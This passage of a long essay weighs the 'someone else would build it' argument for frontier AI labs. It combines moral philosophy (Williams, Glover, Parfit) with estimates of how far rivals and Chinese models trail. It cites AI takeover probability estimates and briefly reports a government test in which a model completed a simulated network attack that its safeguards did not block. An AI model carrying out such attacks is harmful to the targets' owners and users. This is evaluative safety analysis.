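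He conceded that in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, he had been considerably more negative about careful labs because he worried about this kind of acceleration. Once the race was under way, he thought, one more competitor added less to it. If he is right, the same lab could have been wrong to start but right to continue, because it had already done most of the harm that d measures. This is a reason to redo the calculation as conditions change, but also to be suspicious of the argument, since anyone who has started a race can use it to justify staying in.

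Estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) suggest roughly how much risk each month of acceleration adds. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. If time alone explained the difference, and every month counted equally, each month of acceleration would add a little over half a percentage point of risk. Three to five months would add between 1.7 and 2.8 points, a range that includes the 2.5-point break-even in the example.

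This calculation is crude. Much of the difference between Greenblatt's two figures must come from cooperation and effort, which would make an average month worth less. But months probably don't count equally. In Greenblatt's Plan C, a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety work just before it hands over to AI, when researchers would have something close to the dangerous system to study. A month at that stage could be worth far more than a month in 2023.

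Delay could also do harm. 80,000 Hours describes a possible hardware overhang, in which the world keeps making chips while AI research slows down. When research picks up again, developers can use all those chips at once, so progress is faster and leaves less time to adapt at the most dangerous stage. If this effect were large enough, d could be negative, and an extra competitor would make everyone safer by arriving early. A lab that relies on this possibility has to argue for it rather than just assume that d is zero.

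Based on the same numbers, a lab that has joined the race should probably be wary of racing harder. With a safety gap of ten points, raising its chance of arriving first by one point lowers the total risk by a tenth of a point. If powerful AI arriving a month earlier adds half a point of risk, the extra effort does more harm than good when it brings that arrival forward by more than about six days.

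### Leaving while everyone else stays

Labs more often use the argument to explain why they don't leave, and calculating the effect of leaving takes more than reversing the sign of the effect of joining. A common mistake is to remove one lab and assume the others would stay the same. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) says that he feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that anyone trying this thought experiment should also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they went to OpenAI, powerful AI might arrive almost as soon, though OpenAI might be more careful. If they went to governments and independent research groups, the delay might be longer and the outside scrutiny better. The remaining labs might also change their own pace.

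The delay each lab would cause by leaving alone can't be added up to find the delay they would cause by leaving together. Imagine five equal labs, and suppose that if any one of them left, the other four would take over most of its work and powerful AI would arrive only two months later. Each lab's estimate of two months would be correct if it left alone, and the five estimates add up to ten months. But if all five left at once, nobody would be there to take over the work, and the delay might be many years.

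Some people doubt that the labs could ever act together. Karnofsky argues, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), that the AI race is not a coordination problem. Carlsmith writes that some of Anthropic's competitors say they will charge ahead regardless of what anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice would not influence theirs. If so, a lab is right to calculate the effect of its own exit separately, rather than stop because it wants every lab to stop. But how particular rivals would behave can't be worked out from the formula.

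### One employee

An estimate of one employee's effect starts with the company's effect, scaled down. Carlsmith writes that a new member of staff is, to a first approximation, a multiplier of whatever the institution is already doing. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive employees and raises the total risk by 1.5 percentage points, as in the example where d is four. One more employee would add a thousandth of that. If half of the new employee's work would have happened anyway, the employee adds 0.00075 percentage points. Applied to eight billion lives, that is 60,000 expected deaths.

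An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more person working on AI capabilities adds little to the field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the total by only one part in 6,000. The adviser thought that what this person learned could do much more for safety later. That may be true, but only if the later benefit is large, because a small fraction of an enormous harm can still be large. The adviser accepted that the argument does not apply to big actors such as major labs, and 80,000 Hours is wary of it even for individuals because people can use it to justify unethical work.

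Employees of AI labs may also be less replaceable than average. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, according to 80,000 Hours, so an extra recruit probably increases how much work gets done. A person who gets a job offer is also likely to be better at the job than the runner-up. This means that a charity worker like Sophie does more good than her replacement would, but also that someone whose work speeds up a dangerous race does more harm.

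The employee's answer can still differ from the company's, mainly because jobs within a company differ. Suppose a safety researcher at the same harmful lab lowers the risk from its AI, c, by a hundredth of a point more than her replacement would have. This helps only if her lab arrives first, so she lowers the total risk by 0.0025 of a point, more than three times the harm that an average employee adds. If rivals adopt her methods, she does more good. She could be right to work there even though the world would be better off without the lab. Conversely, an engineer who speeds up training at a lab that does good overall could do harm, because the extra speed may add more to d than the lab's better chance of winning is worth.

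Job titles only roughly indicate which of these people an applicant would be. 80,000 Hours thinks that training ever larger models accelerates AI the most, and that adapting finished models for particular uses accelerates it less. But safety work can accelerate AI too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a way to make models do what people want. It also made them more useful, and has arguably sped up the field.

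An employee also has alternatives that a company lacks. A safety researcher who turns down Anthropic can work for a government institute or an independent research group, which may need her more. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on AI safety, and by joining he increased that share. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says his decision to join did not depend on that. If he leaves, he expects it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.

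He is stricter about the company's own case. He does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it, and he writes that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. The case for building it then depends entirely on comparisons like the one in the formula, and he says he is less sure than he would like that these favor Anthropic. He can resign if he changes his mind. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

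## Whether "someone else would have done it" is an excuse

Suppose a lab has honestly worked out its counterfactual impact and found that its participation doesn't make the world worse. That calculation compares outcomes but leaves out who caused them, and most people think it matters who caused a death.

Hinton called "somebody else would have done it" the normal excuse, though people often use it as a justification, which is a stronger claim. Someone who offers a justification argues that the act was not wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies deserving the blame. A woman who kills an attacker to save her own life has a justification, while a man who hits someone in his sleep has an excuse. A lab that says the world is safer because it builds AI is offering a justification. One of its engineers might offer an excuse, that she was 23 and trusted what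 her managers told her, and it could be a good one even if the lab's justification failed.

### George's job

Philosophers still argue about a case Bernard Williams invented in *Against Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on chemical warfare either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides. If George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

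George's situation contains most of the replaceability argument. The research will happen anyway, and if George refuses the post, someone worse will fill it. There is even a weak form of premise 4, since George would do the work with less zeal than the other candidate. Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare, must tell George to take the job and must find that answer obvious. He wondered whether that answer could possibly be right.

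Jonathan Glover gave the best defence of taking the job in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He began with examples that make the argument sound bad. A scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons agrees that his country would do better not to develop them, but says that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa in the same way. The argument also seems to cover hired killers, gas-chamber attendants and police torturers, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs, but few people would accept it from a torturer. Glover nevertheless thought it very hard to refute for anyone who believes that moral decisions should depend mainly on consequences.

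Glover first separated this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they want to do it again but have moral doubts. One of them notices that each bowl holds 100 beans and that nobody would miss a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The bandits eat as much as before and the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager. Glover concluded that someone who causes a hundredth of a harm is responsible for that hundredth, even when no victim could detect it. He called this the principle of divisibility.

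The principle is a reply to an engineer who says that one person among thousands can't matter, but not to one who says that someone else would do the work anyway. If a 101st bandit had been waiting outside the village to take whatever the others left, a bandit who stayed at home would have saved the villagers nothing.

Glover replied that taking or refusing the job also has side effects. If the scientist turns it down, he can look for more useful work that his replacement might not have done. His refusal may make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues who know him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can get away with, he will have to deceive his employers for years, and Glover doubted that people can easily confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives. Small effects can also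 feed on themselves in what Glover called spirals, as when falling confidence in a currency makes more people sell it.

Side effects are often enough to defeat the argument, but Glover admitted that they sometimes aren't. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might weigh everything and find that refusing would do no good. Glover thought it would then be permissible for him to take the job. Refusing would keep his own hands clean, but other people would suffer. In George's case, these would be his children and perhaps the victims of weapons that a keener chemist finished sooner.

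The head of a frontier lab can't simply use this defence. Williams thought George's choice was too private to set a precedent, and supposed that other chemists had probably made up their minds already. Glover said a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, could matter a great deal. When a leading lab holds back, its rivals, its recruits and several governments notice. So even a person who cares only about consequences would need to know how those groups would respond before giving the lab the same advice as George.

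### Two fatal doses

Suppose two people who have never met each put a fatal dose of poison in a man's drink. Either dose would have killed him, so each poisoner can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that justified the poisoning, neither of them would have wronged him. Philosophers call a harm like this overdetermined.

Courts usually decide whether a defendant caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor wrongly declined to see a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The watchman died, but the court found that the doctor's negligence had not caused his death, because he would have died even with proper treatment.

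The same test would clear both poisoners of causing the death. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that in such cases the test "must break down altogether" unless courts also ask whether each act was of a kind that would generally be enough to cause the harm. Courts do make exceptions to the test. In Massachusetts in 1902, two men on noisy motor tricycles passed a horse-drawn wagon, one on each side, and the horse took fright. The court held each man liable for the whole injury, although they had not acted together. Without such exceptions, a victim would be worse off in law for having been wronged twice, and each wrongdoer could escape liability by arguing that the other would have caused the harm anyway.

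George's case is slightly different, because the keener chemist never does the research if George takes the job. It is closer to a shooting in which a second gunman stands ready but doesn't need to fire. Courts convict the man who fired, even if the second gunman would otherwise have killed the victim.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be morally responsible for something he could not have avoided doing. In his example, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, while Black, unknown to him, stands ready to force him if he hesitates. Jones is still responsible, because Black played no part in his decision. Frankfurt did allow an excuse to someone who acts only because he could not have done otherwise. That excuse doesn't cover a lab that builds only because of its rivals. Unlike Black, they affect the decision, but they don't force the lab to build,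 and it can stop even if they continue.

The law settles who is liable, but it doesn't explain why each poisoner acted wrongly if neither made a difference. Derek Parfit tried to explain this in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is to consider only the effects of each act by itself. Parfit argued that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". His best-known example has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. The victims end up in agony, though no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

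Parfit defines the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. It has to be the smallest because a larger group could include bystanders. If two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the gunmen's victim would have lived, but that doesn't make Astaire a murderer. If five labs are all building a system that will cause a catastrophe, and each would finish it even if the other four stopped, the smallest such group is all five. Each lab is then acting wrongly, even though none could have prevented the catastrophe by stopping alone.

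A careful lab might see itself in another of Parfit's cases. X has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thought Y should do it, because Y takes nothing from the man that X has not already taken. A lab could likewise say that others have made the danger unavoidable and that it is saving whoever can still be saved. But the comparison works only once the man has drunk the poison. Until a lab builds the dangerous system, no lab is in Y's position, even if each is sure that another will build it.

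Four years later, in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that the mistake had been his own, and that the effects of single acts can explain these cases after all. He now stressed what each person had reason to believe. Each poisoner had reason to think he was shortening a man's life, so each acted wrongly in the ordinary sense. If they had planned it together, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because his agreement made the other likely to go ahead. It is harder to say what is wrong when two people have made no plan but each knows that the other will act.

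To deal with this, he pictured outcomes as a landscape in which better results are higher ground. In a flat valley, one person who changes course alone makes no difference, though both together could climb out. On a lower peak, one person who changes course alone makes things worse, though a higher peak is there if both go. With two labs in place of his two people, the outcomes look like this:

| | Flat valley | Lower peak |
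|---|---|---|
| Both labs build | Bad | Second-best |
| Only one lab builds | Bad | Bad |
| Neither lab builds | Best | Best |

In the flat valley, holding back can't make the outcome worse and might make it better. Parfit concluded that anyone who cares about outcomes should hold back if there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same. If one lab's restraint would make no difference, as labs using this argument claim, then it would do no harm, and even a small chance that rivals would join in would be a reason to try it.

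A lab can reply that restraint has downsides too, such as lost revenue and delayed medicines. Parfit agreed that when acting alone would otherwise make no difference, even a small downside makes it worse than going along with the others. But a lab that relies on these downsides has to show that they outweigh the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Otherwise it has to show that its absence would make the catastrophe more likely, which depends on premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 alone do not justify building.

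### Integrity

Williams's other example seems to favour the person who takes part. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indigenous captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to let Jim, as an honoured guest, shoot one of them. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The captives beg him to accept. Williams allowed that shooting one man might be the right answer, but he doubted that it was obviously right, as utilitarians must think it is.

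Williams thought utilitarians missed that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If only outcomes count, Pedro can give Jim a duty to kill by being ready to kill more people himself. Likewise, a reckless lab could oblige a careful one to build almost anything by being about to build it itself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* quotes Williams's complaint that making a man give up his own commitments whenever doing so would produce the best outcome will "alienate him in a real sense from his actions".

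Glover answered that integrity can be a kind of self-regard. He criticized a line in the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a brave man refuses to take part in lies, so that even if they come into the world and rule it, they don't do so through him. Glover admired people who live like this and noted that Solzhenitsyn's example had done enormous good, but he thought that we confuse admiring a person with agreeing about what to do. If Jim said "I just can't make myself do it", Glover would see a fine trait that had too strong a hold on him. If Jim said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must keep his integrity even if nineteen more people died, Glover would think he valued his own virtue too highly.

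Glover seems right that enough deaths would outweigh integrity. But a lab's position is weaker than Jim's in two respects. The people Jim might shoot are asking him to accept the offer, and they know what will happen if he doesn't. Most of the people whose lives a lab puts at risk never agreed to it, and the lab is relying on its own estimate that a rival would be more dangerous.

Integrity also supports permissions more readily than duties. It can explain why Coxon was entitled to leave Anthropic even if he might have done more good by staying. It does not show that Hubinger was wrong to stay, because he might see alignment work as the commitment he would betray by leaving.

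### Complicity

The philosopher Christopher Kutz gave a different reason in *Complicity* (2000). He argued that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. The raids involved more than a thousand aircraft, and the city was already burning when many of the crews dropped their bombs. Each airman took part in burning the city, though hardly any of them could have saved a life by staying on the ground.

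Kutz's principle applies most naturally to employees, investors and suppliers, who knowingly help a company carry out its plans. It applies less easily to rival labs, which have no joint plan and are trying to beat one another. And a lab that builds a catastrophic system has done so directly, rather than being merely complicit in what another lab might have done.

Some philosophers think that taking part has no moral weight of its own. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, denies that Parfit's point about sets of acts concerns the worth of mere participation. A consequentialist can go further and ask who is better off if an airman refuses to fly and another man takes his seat. If nobody is, his refusal again looks like a concern for clean hands.

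Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree, depending on how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, what she knows and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Complicity can also be the right choice. One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Leaders of the genocide controlled many of the camps and diverted aid to their own forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, withdrew. Other aid workers stayed to keep refugees alive, and they may have been right to stay even if doing so also helped murderers.

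This account is more useful to someone deciding whether to work at a lab, because it doesn't treat complicity as an automatic reason to leave. A safety researcher who wants the race to slow down contributes less to the danger, and shares less of the purpose behind it, than an engineer who wants to win. Her reason for staying still has to outweigh what she contributes, and "someone else would do my job" is relevant to whether it does, but not decisive.

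### If everyone may say it

Many people respond to George by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned like that. If every lab can excuse itself by saying that the others would have built the dangerous system anyway, then no lab is responsible for a catastrophe that they could have prevented together. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes the same problem with two factories on a river. Both dump their waste, and the pollution from either one is enough to kill the fish, so neither could have saved the fish by acting differently. If a factory is responsible only when it could have prevented the deaths, then neither is responsible, which the paper calls a responsibility gap.

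Glover didn't think the question "What if everyone did that?" could rescue the case against taking the job. He relied on the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe "that". The result would be terrible if all scientists worked on chemical weapons, but George proposes only that qualified chemists should accept weapons jobs when someone equally qualified would otherwise take them. If everyone followed that rule, each would accept only where refusing would have prevented nothing, so the test gives the same answer as asking what difference George makes.

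Other philosophers tried to save the test by leaving some facts about other people's behaviour out of the description. Glover objected that this can be disastrous. A country facing nuclear-armed enemies might reason that it would be best if every country disarmed, and so disarm alone and be destroyed.

Lyons's point is sound, but it takes the other chemists' willingness as given. If they all refused, none could truthfully say that someone else would do it. George can do little to change the others' minds if they are strangers, but the heads of the frontier labs are a small group, several of whom have worked together, and they can talk to one another.

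In 1984 Parfit argued that people who have done the best they can alone may still not have done what they ought. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and if they could have persuaded the group to act, they should have done so. A lab that could not have prevented a catastrophe by stopping might still be to blame for never seriously trying to get the others to stop with it. A lab that tried hard and failed would have a much better excuse.

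At the end of his essay, where he said he was hiding the point, Glover warned that when the argument does justify taking part, it may sometimes be better not to say so publicly. The worry, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, is that people would use specious versions of the argument to rationalize terrible behaviour. AI companies state their reasoning openly, which makes it easier for outsiders to check but also for a careless company to borrow.

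### Advice and blame

The question of whether "someone else would have done it" is a good reason can come up before a person acts, when she needs advice, or afterwards, when other people are deciding whether to blame her. Parfit illustrated the difference with ten miners trapped by a flood in one of two shafts, equally likely to be in either. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third gate, and nobody should blame them for the one death, even though closing one of the other gates would have saved all ten.

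On this view, a lab that builds a catastrophic system isn't automatically to blame, because it might have acted well on the evidence it had. But the evidence has to support what it believed. Parfit wrote that if a person's beliefs are unreasonable, "they cannot justify his acts." A lab that wanted to build, and so convinced itself that its rivals were reckless, would not be justified, and its sincerity could at most be a partial excuse.

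Motives also affect blame. If two labs trained the same model, one for the money and the other only to forestall a worse lab, most people would judge the first more harshly, as they would judge Pedro more harshly than Jim. *Overdetermination and Obligation* goes further and argues, against Parfit's earlier view, that when no single act makes a difference, people's intentions help determine whether they may act at all, and whether they are liable to punishment or owe compensation. Blame also doesn't shrink when more people share in the wrong. Parfit thought that his two murderers did not each deserve only half the blame that a lone murderer would.

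Even someone who was justified in causing harm may still have to pay for it. In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court heard a case about a steamship whose crew had kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm. The waves threw the ship against the dock, which damaged the dock. The court accepted that the crew had been right to stay, since leaving would have been reckless. It still made the shipowner pay for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

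A lab could likewise be right to build AI and still be responsible for what its systems do. It could pay compensation for a cyberattack or an accident that killed dozens of people, but it could not compensate anyone for human extinction, and nobody would be left to hold it accountable. A lab can only answer for extinction, the outcome its leaders fear most, in advance, by explaining its reasons to people outside the company while they can still reject them.

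## Whether someone else would build it, and how soon

Premises 1 and 2 are predictions, so outsiders can test them without trusting a lab's account of its motives. But "someone else will build it" is too vague to test until its proponents specify who would build it, how much later, and how capable it would be. For example, evidence could refute the claim that OpenAI would match Anthropic's best model within two months if Anthropic stopped today, but not the claim that AI is coming anyway, which would still be true if it arrived fifty years later.

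The level of capability matters because a rival can match the leader in one skill long before another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists a dozen ways for a country to lead in AI, from cyber offence to factory use, and notes that different countries can lead in different ways. The skills that matter most here are those that could cause a catastrophe, such as hacking and AI research, so a rival that matches the leader only at designing web pages has not replaced it.

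### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that inventions grow out of earlier ones, so that once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was going to build a steamboat. In "The Myth of the Sole Inventor" (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley found the same pattern in inventions that schoolbooks credit to a lone genius. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the patent office on the same day in 1876, and Edison improved on light bulbs that others had already made.

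If Bell had never lived, the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries, meaning those made independently by more than one researcher. He thought they were the normal case in science, and that many discoveries look unique only because other researchers gave up once they read the winner's paper. But the discoverers were within a year of each other in only about a fifth of his cases, and in about a third they were at least ten years apart, which is as long as Greenblatt's most hopeful plan allows for safety work.

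Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out whatever nobody discovered or followed up. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. People had noticed similar effects many times in earlier centuries and done little about them.

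AI is more like the telephone than like penicillin, since several rich teams want the same thing and know that the others want it too. But a second frontier model requires chips and electricity that few organisations can afford, so Premise 2 depends less on how often people independently have the same idea than on who has the equipment.

### The labs nearest the front

Anthropic's decision to keep its first Claude model for research is the closest thing to a test of premise 2. The company trained the model in the spring of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding the model back delayed the first popular chatbot by several months at most, and OpenAI became the company the public knew best.

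This supports premise 2 less than it seems to. Anthropic held back a product but continued the research. OpenAI already had a comparable model, so it only had to adapt and release it, which takes far less time than building one. OpenAI also wasn't acting independently. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

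The leading labs have stayed close since then. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third. Arbel and Tokson (2026) observe in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the labs change places in such rankings every month or so.

The research group Epoch AI measures the distance between labs with an index that combines dozens of tests into a single scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. At the end of 2025, Google's best model scored 154, OpenAI's 152 and Anthropic's 150, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, appeared. At that rate, going from Anthropic's score to Google's would take about three and a half months. If Google had closed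 its AI lab that December, OpenAI would have needed about two months to match Google's score.

The shortage of chips limits who else could build it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. A newcomer would have to buy or rent computing power on a scale that few can manage, so "someone else" means a handful of well-known companies.

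Even in a concentrated field, however, the existing companies can take a departing lab's place. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. If it closed, they would use those chips themselves or lease them to someone else, and many of its researchers would presumably find work at the same companies. To cause a longer delay by leaving, a lab would have to take its chips and its people out of the field, which it mostly can't do.

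### How far behind China is

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run and modify). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models at one kind of coding, and that Americans had previously taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Other measures also suggested the two countries were nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% in Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the gap at around 3% in October.

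A gap of 3% doesn't tell anyone how long it would take to close. When a test is easy enough for the best models, they all score near the top, and a large difference in ability looks small. Estimates in months are more useful, and they show a clearer American lead:

| Comparison | When | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models and best American ones | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
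| DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier | May 2026 | About 8 |
| Best open-weight models and best closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Kimi K3 and the American frontier | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Moonshot or Z.AI catching up with Claude Mythos Preview | Forecast made in July 2026 | 8.6 to 8.8 |

The averages come from Epoch AI, and the estimate for DeepSeek comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last two rows come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), who used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 on Epoch's index. On Artificial Analysis' index, which gives more weight to everyday coding and office tasks, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind.

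The forecast in the last row is much longer than the figure above it because it estimates a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Here, that level was set by a model Anthropic had announced in April. The row above gives a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader had the ability that the follower has now. Replaceability depends on the forward-looking gap, because it is the time until somebody else can do what the departing lab can do today. This gap is also harder to estimate, and scaling01's full range runs from about seven months to more than twelve.

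A follower's lag in months can shrink without the follower getting any closer in ability, because a given gap represents fewer months when the leaders improve faster. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed the leaders by eight points on its index in early 2026. If the leaders were improving by 14 points a year, that gap would be nearly seven months, but Epoch measured a lag of four months, which suggests that the leaders were improving unusually fast.

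The lag also seems to be longer for some dangerous skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes. In one, models had to exploit known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, the most serious result, in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the American models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17.

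However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack. It also scored 32% on the browser test, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) judged was probably the best open-weight model when it was released. Chinese developers may reach the most dangerous capabilities late, but they are approaching them quickly.

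Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. One of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

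China makes up for some of this by having more labs. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading labs with a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese lab stopped, others could take its place, so premise 2 is probably even truer of a single lab there. But dozens of labs competing for the same scarce chips can't each train a frontier model. They are also short of money, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

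Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to practical use. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious, and DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is AGI. But if the government doesn't share that goal, American labs may be wrong to assume that it would fund a project like theirs if they stopped.

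### Followers that copy

Some of China's progress comes from American models. Developers can train a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic says the four companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

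These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has an interest in them. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company cited distillation when it asked for tighter controls on exports to China.

Rivals can also learn from a model without using its answers. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and competitors moved their efforts to it. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. By contrast, leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

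Copying keeps rivals close behind the leader, which makes them look like ready replacements. It also weakens the replaceability argument, because a follower that depends on the leader slows down when the leader does. In an illustration with invented numbers, a follower is six months behind and moves at the leader's speed, but gets 40% of that speed from copying. If the leader stops, the follower can go on copying the leader's last model, so it draws level after six months. It then has nothing left to copy and slows to 60% of its earlier speed. A capability that the leader would have reached in 12 months takes the follower 6 + 12/0.6 = 26 months. A follower that started six months behind and moved at the leader's speed without copying would need 18. Dependence on the leader therefore raises the delay from six months to 14.

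If the leader slows down without stopping, the same follower can catch up but can't overtake it unless the leader drops below 60% of its old speed. Bauschard quotes Amodei as limiting any slowdown by American labs to the size of their lead over China, but they might be able to slow for longer if they stay above that speed.

*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI alone, makes the same point about countries. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, an American slowdown might slow both countries without a treaty. It adds that labs could slow their public releases more than their internal research, which would give followers less to build on while preserving the labs' lead. That would ease the fear of China but do little about the risk of an accident inside a lab.

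The share of China's speed that comes from copying is therefore one of the most important numbers in the debate, and nobody has measured it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks instead how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. It separates what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips. If American labs stopped, though, only the supply of new models to copy would end. Chinese labs could keep using the smuggled chips, which by Epoch's central estimate made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025.

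In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, which provided a rough test of how soon others could build similar models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Z.AI had missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because of these safeguards. An American rule that took effect on 19 November also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months.

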